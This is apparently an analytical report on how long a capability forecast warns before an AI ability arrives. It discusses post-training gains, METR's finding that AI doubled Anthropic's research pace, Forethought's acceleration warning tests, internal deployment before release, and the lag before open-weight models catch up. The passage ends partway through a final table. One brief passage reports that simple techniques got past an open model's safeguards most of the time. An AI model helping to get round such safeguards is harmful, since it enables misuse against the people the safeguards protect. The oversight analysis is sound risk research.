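A one-off gain shortens the warning from every forecast by the same number of months, up to the full length of the warning. A twofold gain removes 3.1 months and a tenfold gain removes 10.2. Forecasts that reach only four times ahead are therefore the most likely to lose all their warning. If P is above four, they give none, because someone can bring an existing model up to the forecast ability.

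A gain can also arrive partway through the wait. Suppose the frontier starts level with the reference model, and a lab finds a twofold gain four months later. Effective compute has by then grown about 2.5-fold, so the gain raises it to nearly five times the reference model's compute. The ability expected at four times the reference model's compute therefore appears immediately, two months before the original date.

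The formula is different for gains that recur. If new post-training methods multiply the gain by p every year, p joins the other growth rates:

$$t = \frac{\ln N}{\ln g + \ln a + \ln p}$$

With p = 2, a fourfold multiple gives 4.9 months of warning and a hundredfold multiple gives 16.2. A single twofold gain at the start gives 3.1 and 17.3 months instead, so it shortens the warning more than p = 2 does when the multiple is small and less when it is large. At a multiple of 30, both give exactly a year.

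Davidson and colleagues expect some post-training enhancements, including tools, agents and fine-tuning data, to keep improving. But they suggest that taking a vote among a model's own answers may be a one-time gain, because it is hard to see a much better version of so simple an idea. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, an Alignment Forum post, tried to work out how such gains accumulate, for use in risk assessments, but describes itself as including a lot of guesswork.

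The main question about reinforcement learning is how long developers can keep increasing it. Ord estimates from OpenAI's published charts that they must use 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute to match the benefit of 100 times more compute per answer. They could afford such increases at first because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute grows by only about 9%. Once it equals pretraining compute, as a chart from xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord therefore expected inexpensive increases in reinforcement learning to produce only one or two more jumps in capability after GPT-5.

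According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep up their rate of increase for only one to two years. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to Ord, points out that the data on reinforcement-learning returns are thin and that the cost of reaching a given ability falls quickly, so longer reasoning that only rich users can afford now may be cheap in a year.

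Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same gain twice. The threefold efficiency rate comes from pretraining loss and leaves out most post-training gains, so a separate P is appropriate. Epoch AI's tenfold guess already includes those gains. Adding a separate twofold gain to it would wrongly cut the warning that a fourfold multiple gives from 4.3 months to 2.1.

MIRI's 60-fold catch-up rate has the same problem because it is based on the benchmark scores of finished models. A commenter on the estimate gave reasoning training as one reason to think the rate is too high. The estimate's author replied that reasoning training is algorithmic progress, much as the Transformer was, but accepted that extra compute per answer might make the comparison unfair. Either classification can work if the forecaster uses it throughout. Reinforcement learning also uses training compute, so when a gain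 comes from a much larger reinforcement-learning run, part of it may already be included in g.

### Fine-tuning gives early access

Snell and colleagues' emergence forecasts depend on weaker models succeeding with fine-tuning before stronger models succeed with ordinary prompting. If no fine-tuned model rose above chance, the researchers would have no bend to fit or extrapolate. For anyone who can repeat the fine-tuning, P is therefore at least as large as N, and the wait is zero.

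The furthest successful forecast on the MMLU exam questions looked ahead to models trained with 4.3 times more compute, so fine-tuning must have been worth at least that much compute to some of the weaker models. A ministry might have taken this to mean at least ten months of warning from compute growth alone, but someone with the weaker models and the right fine-tuning examples already had access to the ability.

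The shift also occurred on the difficult APPS programming problems, in models with at most about a fifth of the compute that Snell and colleagues forecast would be needed with ordinary prompting. Fine-tuning often needed only a few hundred examples to produce an effect.

The early access that fine-tuning gives may not include much ability, because some of the score gains come from shortcuts. For example, always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6% on the GSM8K maths problems. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may help less with tasks that combine many skills, such as those AI agents do. Fine-tuning also requires examples of the task, and good examples of some dangerous tasks may be scarce or secret.

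The relevant date depends on who has access to the model. A forecast for ordinary prompting is suitable for people who can only type questions into a chatbot. Its date can be too late for the developer's staff, customers allowed to fine-tune the model, and anyone who has downloaded or stolen its weights. For these groups, a cautious planner should assume that the ability arrives with the fine-tuned reference model, unless tests show that fine-tuning doesn't help.

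### The faster trend after September 2024

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index shows how much post-training changed the overall pace of progress. The index uses the method from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The method assumes nothing about how ability depends on time or training compute, so a change in the trend can't result from such an assumption.

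Epoch AI fitted one line to the scores of the 10 non-reasoning models that set records between March 2023 and February 2025, and another to those of 13 record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026. Scores rose about 6 points a year for the non-reasoning models and 14 for the reasoning models that replaced them at the frontier. Epoch AI's dashboard still showed 14 points a year in November 2026, so the slowdown that Ord and the companies had expected from reinforcement learning had not appeared in the index. Better pretraining or longer reasoning could have made up the difference, so they may still have been right about reinforcement learning.

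The change brought both a one-time jump in scores and faster improvement afterward. In September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. After that, frontier scores rose as much in a little over five months as non-reasoning models' scores had risen in a year. A forecaster who had extended the old line would have expected a score of about 144 in June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, which the old line would not have reached until 2029.

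Someone watching only pretraining compute would have had little reason to expect o1 and GPT-5 to outscore GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model, scored 137.6 in February 2025. Two months earlier, o1 had scored 142.7, probably with less training compute. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Transformer reports that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining if OpenAI had kept to the pattern of its earlier releases. OpenAI instead trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5 and concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). A forecaster who took a 10²⁷ FLOP run as the sign of the next big advance would have missed GPT-5.

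The exact start and cause of the speed-up are less clear. An earlier Epoch AI analysis placed the break in the index in April 2024, five months before o1, and a similar break in METR's time horizons that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that within the same few months developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and longer reasoning, which makes it hard to attribute the speed-up to any one of them.

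Another objection is that the speed-up may be confined to tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check whether an answer is right, and the three measures on which Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration draw heavily on programming and mathematics. A fourth, based on the WeirdML machine-learning tasks, showed none. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers had not focused on in reinforcement learning. But the measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change.

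Other tests partly support the objection. In Epoch AI's 2025 comparison, reasoning models did hardly any better at creative writing or working out where a photograph was taken. However, only about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on one test of open-ended, creative answers. Benchmarks tend to have clear right answers, so the other nine-tenths probably overstate how widely the gains apply.

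The dangerous abilities that worry governments also differ in how easily results can be checked. A program can quickly check whether a software attack works, so the faster trend is the safer assumption for a forecast about hacking. Checking whether advice would help someone produce a pathogen can take weeks in a laboratory, and progress there may have been slower. Relying on that slower progress to continue would be risky, because OpenAI has already developed general methods for training models on tasks whose results are hard to check.

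## When AI speeds up AI research

Every conversion so far has used a constant annual growth factor for effective compute. If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, that factor will rise because each generation of models will help developers find the next improvements sooner. Last year's factor will then be too low for next year, and the arrival date will depend on how the factor changes until the capability arrives.

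### Adding up a changing rate

Let r be the growth rate of effective compute on a logarithmic scale, so that ninefold growth a year means r = ln 9, or about 2.2. If r varies, the ability arrives when the growth accumulated since the start reaches ln N:

$$\int_0^t r(u)\,du = \ln N$$

With a constant rate, the left side is just rt, which gives the earlier formula.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also applies a faster rate to its example of ninefold yearly growth, threefold each from compute and efficiency. Anthropic defines doubled progress as two years' progress in one year, which raises yearly growth from ninefold to 81-fold. A fourfold multiple then gives 3.8 months of warning instead of 7.6. Both periods run from when the frontier matches the reference model to when a developer finishes training the first model with the ability.

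The table gives the number of months to arrival at each rate. It also includes a case in between, where growth starts at ninefold a year and its pace doubles smoothly every twelve months.

| Compute multiple N | Constant 9× a year | Pace doubles every year | Constant 81× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 25.2 | 15.5 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 | 37.7 | 20.0 | 18.9 |

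Gradual acceleration only slightly reduces the warning from a short forecast, because the ability arrives before the pace has changed much. The fourfold forecast loses just over a month, while the thousandfold forecast loses nearly half its warning. One-off post-training gains, by contrast, reduce the warning from short forecasts the most.

A sudden change in pace is worse for someone already relying on a forecast. Suppose a ministry has a forecast of 7.6 months, and after three months the pace doubles without anyone outside the company noticing. The ministry thinks it has 4.6 months left, but it has 2.3. A later slowdown doesn't restore the lost time. If the pace doubled for six months and then returned to normal, every ability that had been more than a year away would still arrive six months early.

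### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most direct evidence of such a change is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them.

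The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, METR found that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

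METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The switch to reasoning models is an obvious candidate for some of the change, although Epoch AI found that several other accelerating curves also fitted its data well.

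Readers can't check METR's main conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions cover METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which an outsider would need to update the efficiency rate in a compute-multiple forecast.

Outsiders also have trouble seeing an acceleration in released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with Anthropic having made one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Only the scores of unreleased models make that explanation untenable. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

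### Why faster test progress is not faster compute growth

It is tempting to take METR's factor of two and double r. Suppose an index score S rises with the logarithm of effective compute E:

$$S = k \ln E + \text{constant} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{dS}{dt} = k\,r$$

Scores can rise twice as fast either because r has doubled or because k has doubled, so that the same growth in effective compute adds twice as many points. Reinforcement learning on programming problems could raise k for a programming-heavy index but do little for an ability the index doesn't cover. A multiple fitted to pretraining loss is an even less direct measure of capability, since training after pretraining can raise scores without making the model better at predicting text.

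A fourfold multiple gives a wait of 6.1 months at fivefold compute growth and threefold efficiency growth. If the whole measured speed-up carried over to the forecast ability, that wait would shrink to 3.2 months at METR's central figure of 1.9, or to between 5.6 and 2.1 months across the range from 1.1 to 2.9. If none of it carried over, the wait would still be 6.1 months. A planner can use these as scenarios, but METR's data don't establish which one applies to a particular dangerous ability.

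METR's other main measure, the time horizon, has the same problem. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

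Doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, close to Anthropic's ninefold. But this growth is in hours of human work, so it can't be used in the formula with a fourfold multiple of training compute. The result, 7.2 months, would look plausible but be meaningless, because there is no fixed conversion between the two units. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, compares the recent pace with an older trend in which horizons doubled every seven months, and suggests that progress may now depend less on compute than people had thought.

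The measured tasks also leave out much of what researchers do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks too. But developers can't easily use reinforcement learning to teach a model to choose a research direction, because it can take a long time to find out whether a choice was good.

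### Anthropic's threshold and its research share

Anthropic's policy treats doubled progress as a capability threshold. The threshold is met if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" progress at twice the rate it would have without much help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed significantly. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Alternatively, the threshold is met if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

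On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the prospectus covers where the research is heading.

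Including expected progress was sensible, since a company that waits to observe a doubling has already lost some of its warning. But outsiders then have to trust forecasts they can't see. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version of the report, Anthropic called it plausible that the factor exceeded two. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators.

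In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic's November statement came almost four months late. At 81-fold annual growth, that delay is as long as all the warning a fourfold multiple gives.

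In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, which is a reason for caution. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

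Claude's share of the work doesn't directly show how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work that humans lead, or smaller, if checking Claude's work takes up much of the time saved.

### What limits the speed-up

AI can write research code much faster than it can obtain chips. A gigawatt data centre still takes about two years to build, so in the short run AI-assisted research mostly raises algorithmic efficiency. If compute keeps growing by a factor g a year, and efficiency had been growing by a factor a, then doubling total progress requires efficiency to improve m times as fast, where

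$$\ln g + m \ln a = 2(\ln g + \ln a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 2 + \frac{\ln g}{\ln a}$$

In Anthropic's example, where both factors are three, m is 3. With fivefold compute growth and threefold efficiency growth, m is about 3.5. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) makes the same argument and arrives at roughly 2.5 to 3. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

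AI must speed up researchers even more than that, because they also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the pace of progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Cotra also allows for ideas getting harder to find as developers use up the easy ones faster, and estimates that the required uplift is perhaps tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold. These self-reports are weak evidence, and the tenfold figure is also uncertain because it relies on a simple model.

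The amount of code produced is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) showed that if coding and other research work are poor substitutes, AI would have to speed up coding at least 23-fold to produce that much code, because researchers would spend less of their time coding and more on whatever else was holding them up. Kwa thinks it plausible that coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual researchers get done, which is still far less than the eightfold increase in code.

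Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's guess that AI is responsible for 80% of the speed-up. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so Anthropic would have had good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

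Tripling the pace through labour alone would take 7.4 times the labour. If research compute also tripled, three times the labour would be enough. With this growth in research compute included, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is different from research compute. The dispute matters for warning because a speed-up that depends on more chips for experiments will slow when chips run short.

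Data may be another limit. In small-model experiments, Patel and Han attributed more of the past efficiency gains to better data than to better model design. AI can generate and filter text quickly, but faster coding doesn't shorten a laboratory experiment whose result a model needs to learn from. If recent gains come mainly from scaling up reinforcement learning, *METR Time Horizons* predicts that this will probably not last much more than another year.

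### How it could compound

The opposing argument is that each improvement makes the next one easier to get. More capable models speed up researchers further, and more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. Revenue can add to this feedback loop by paying for more compute. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

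Suppose that the growth rate rises with effective compute as $r = r_0 E^{\beta}$, with E counted from 1 at the start. The arrival time is then

$$t = \frac{1 - N^{-\beta}}{\beta\, r_0}$$

If growth starts at ninefold a year and its pace doubles with each ninefold rise in effective compute, β is about 0.32. A fourfold multiple then gives 6.1 months of warning, a thousandfold multiple gives only 15.4, and no multiple gives more than 17.3. Real progress can't follow this curve to the point where growth becomes infinite, but long-range forecasts would lose most of their warning well before then. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds research labour, β is negative and warning times get longer.

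Nobody has measured β. Forethought, a research organisation, concluded that if progress compounded without new chips, limited compute for experiments and months-long training runs would slow it but might not stop it, since better algorithms also make experiments and training runs quicker. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of METR's work on bottlenecks, so others cannot check this finding, and it carries less weight.

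### When past pace gives no warning

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) proposes that companies watch for acceleration before it becomes dangerous. It sets the danger level at AI that makes software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23, and the first warning sign at twice as fast. Software progress excludes growth in training compute, while Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of total progress. In Anthropic's example, doubling total progress without faster compute growth means tripling algorithmic progress, so its threshold roughly matches Forethought's danger level, not the first warning sign. The match is approximate because the baseline periods differ.

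The warning sign takes months to confirm. To avoid reacting to a lucky streak, Forethought asks for three years' worth of progress within 18 months, plausibly due to AI. If compute grows fivefold a year and the doubled pace of efficiency gains means ninefold a year instead of threefold, effective compute would grow about 300-fold over those 18 months. When AI is very likely the cause, Forethought would accept one year's worth of progress within six months, during which effective compute would grow almost sevenfold. In both cases, an ability with a multiple of four would arrive before the sign was confirmed.

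Forethought acknowledges that a sudden acceleration would make this sign useless, because little time would pass between a doubled and a tripled pace. It recommends measuring every two months, but even then, if software progress abruptly became ten times as fast, effective compute would grow about eightfold before the next measurement. Forecasts of the acceleration haven't been reliable either. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

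Forethought's backup is to test what a new model can do before researchers rely on it. A company might give the model ten AI research tasks and argue that it can't greatly accelerate progress if it fails to do five of them by itself. If the model passes, the company pauses development and lets a few employees use it in a controlled trial. The test doesn't have to measure the speed-up, but failing it must mean that a large speed-up is very unlikely. This is hard to guarantee. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, yet found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. A test of fully autonomous work could therefore miss an acceleration that comes from humans and AI working together.

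## When the warning period starts and ends

Usable lead time differs from arrival time because it starts and ends at different points. It starts when a decision-maker reads the forecast, some time after the reference model is finished. It ends when the event they need to be ready for happens, which may be the day the first model with the ability finishes training, or months later.

### The late start

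Before a forecast can help anyone, the reference model has to exist, researchers have to run their experiments on it, and the result has to reach someone who can act on it. A developer can begin the experiments as soon as training ends. Outsiders have to wait for the model's release, and they usually need its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if their method involves fine-tuning.

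By the time a forecast is ready, the next large training run has often begun. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, a fourfold multiple gives 6.1 months between the end of the reference model's training and the end of training for the first model with the ability. If training that model takes six months, the developer has to start within days of finishing the reference model. Epoch AI estimates that the limit for a training run is about nine months, and a run that long would have to start before the reference model was finished. A fourfold forecast will therefore rarely arrive in time to affect the decision to start the run. It can still affect whether the developer completes the run, which tests it prepares and how well it protects the trained model.

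### Which event ends the warning

| Event | Harm that can begin | Who has to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Training ends | Theft of the weights | The developer's security staff |
| Staff start using the model | Accidents and misuse inside the company, faster AI research | The developer and anyone overseeing it |
| Public release | Misuse through the developer's own service | The developer and regulators |
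| A model of similar ability becomes downloadable | Misuse with the safeguards removed | Anyone the ability could be used against |
| Wide use | Lost jobs, strain on schools, courts and other institutions | Employers and governments |

These events don't always happen in this order, and some may never happen. If a developer publishes a model's weights on release day, two of them happen at once. The release date can also differ by country. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 model releases from 2018 to 2026, reports that companies sometimes released models late in those markets or not at all. A later local release gives a European regulator more time to prepare for misuse by local customers, but not for a cyberattack launched from a country that already has the model.

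Wide use is the hardest event to put a date on. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. An ability therefore becomes cheap and easy to get within that time, but employers may take much longer to reorganise work around it.

### Testing and use before release

Outside testing usually takes a small part of the time before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the access periods that developers and testers have disclosed. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, the longest recent period on the list. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 that November and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026. Apollo Research, another evaluator, gave no formal assessment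 of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. Under an EU code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. The list's compiler used an AI model for the research and only spot-checked the results. Many developers disclose no figure.

A model usually exists for longer than these periods suggest. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before launch. Dario Amodei said in early 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic released one version of that model in June 2024 and another in October, so the gap between training and release was two to nine months.

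The evidence about internal use itself is better for 2026. METR's assessment of Anthropic includes a chart that dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Brinton used the chart to compare Anthropic's best internal and public models each day from late February to late September. The internal models led by an average of about 5 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

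Converting those points to months requires assuming a pace of progress. If Anthropic's index has the same scale as Epoch AI's, 5 points would equal a little over four months at the long-run rate of 14 points a year. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by 8 points, or four months, in early 2026. At that faster pace of 2 points a month, 5 points would equal two and a half months.

Most Anthropic employees could use a Mythos-class model about six weeks before selected organisations that defend important software, and about 15 weeks before the public. They had access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from late February 2026. On 7 April the company announced the model and gave it to those organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. It delayed a general release because, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*, no developer had yet built strong enough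 safeguards against misuse of such a model. The public got Claude Fable 5, a version of the next Mythos model with added safeguards, in about the second week of June.

Internal use can change a company's pace during those weeks. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, calling GPT-6 Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. He said it had brought some of the company's plans forward by six months. A competitor or regulator who starts counting at release misses this period of internal use.

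Some models may never be released to the public. Mills (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe. If a developer keeps a model for its own use, the model could still be stolen or misused internally, but a regulator whose duties begin at release has no release date to prepare for.

Several people have proposed rules for this period. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) describes Amodei's suggestion that a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a better one. Patel would also require the model to be in public use for at least 90 days first. Brinton would let labs use only publicly released models for their research. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed wait of ten days, perhaps rising to 90, before staff can use a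 model for anything except safety testing.

These rules would give different people more time. The fixed testing period delays the start of internal use, so it lengthens the developer's warning. Patel's rule lets outsiders see sooner what the lab has, but the public could also misuse the model sooner if the lab would otherwise have held it back. None of these rules delays theft, because the weights already exist during the wait.

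### How soon downloadable models catch up

Researchers measure the open-weight lag by finding when a closed model first reached the score of the best downloadable one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated an overall lag of 93 days on 3 December 2026. The leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

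The 93 days include the 29 days after Kimi's developer published the weights. The lag on the day the weights came out, 64 days, is the better figure for the end of a warning period. On the same measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Raschka counts from the closed model's public release, so anyone who knew of the ability while it was still internal had more warning.

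The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months for two earlier open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

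The short end of AISI's range comes from 70 separate tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did as well as closed models released four months before it. The long end comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. On one 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI trusts the network results less because it has fewer such tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers tune open models to well-known tests.

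The lag can also be much shorter for a particular skill. SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* reported that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at finding software flaws less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, although AISI's broader tests placed GLM-5.2 well behind. A defender who relied on the average lag would have overestimated the warning time for bug-finding.

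Downloadable weights matter because nobody can recall them. In June 2026 the US government had Anthropic take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, and SecureWorld reports that the company complied within hours. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were out.

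### Preparing while others catch up

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why leading developers reach an ability before others do, and why others later reach it too. Better chips give a developer more operations per dollar, and better algorithms give more performance per operation. As a result, a given performance costs less to reach each year, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance each year (the performance effect), so the biggest spenders reach new abilities first and can stay ahead while older abilities spread.

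The simplest version assumes that every developer's budget stays fixed and that all developers benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. A smaller developer's wait then follows the earlier formula for the spread of an ability, with budgets in dollars instead of compute. Yearly gains of threefold from algorithms and 1.35-fold from hardware cut the cost of an ability about fourfold a year, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches it 20 months after the leader.

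Open models have caught up much faster than that. Their developers have raised budgets and can learn from the leaders' models, and estimates of catch-up efficiency are far above threefold a year. Pilz and colleagues say their assumptions are simplifications. They note that leaders can lengthen the interval by spending more or keeping their methods secret, and that a leader ends it immediately by publishing its weights.

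They call the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious users a critical period, during which governments and companies can build defences. For example, leading developers could use their better models to detect attacks by weaker ones, and governments could tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The period may start late, because a developer that tests poorly may not find an ability until many people have access to it. A good forecast can lengthen the period by letting people prepare before the ability exists.

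Project Glasswing is the clearest attempt to use such a period. It helped defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in late August, a little under five months after the project began. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, consider GLM-5.3 strong at building complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview was. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

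Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. Once open models can do this, attackers can use a published fix to try to build an attack before users install it, so defenders have to finish most of the work before the models' weights are released.

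Defenders also don't automatically get the leaders' best models. Axios reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach because the safeguards on American frontier models stopped them from helping. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need access to the most advanced cyber tools, far more than a programme for selected partners can serve.

Theft could remove the interval. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that internal models are tempting targets for foreign governments. A thief who copies the weights when training ends gets the ability on the same day as the developer, possibly before any defender knows it exists. Defenders therefore can't rely on the average lag between closed and open models if weights are stolen.

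It is less clear how much harm follows when the interval ends. A few weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that even an open release of Mythos in April would have sped up existing cyber risks without changing their nature. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by that view but is nervous about it after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October strained emergency response teams. The timing alone doesn't show that open weights caused the wave. Lambert also points out that attackers need more than a flaw. To use the Firefox attack, they still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

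Cybersecurity may also be unusually favourable to defenders, because the same ability both finds flaws and helps to fix them. Pilz and colleagues give a biological example where defenders may lack this advantage. Even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. A lead of several months in AI would then help defenders much less.

### One forecast, three lead times

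In this hypothetical case, a lab finishes a frontier model on 1 January and uses it as the reference model for a forecast about hacking. The forecast multiple is four. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold, the lab finishes training the first model with the forecast hacking ability on about 7 July. The experiments take two months, so the lab's managers read the forecast on 1 March. A regulator and the people who defend hospital networks read it on 1 May, after the lab has written it up.

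The lab's staff start using the new model as soon as training ends. The lab releases it to the public three months later, and an open model catches up six and a half months after that, which matches the current lag in cybersecurity.

| Who is preparing, and for what | Reads the forecast | Has to be ready by | Usable lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab, for use by its own staff | 1 March | 7 July | 4.2 months |
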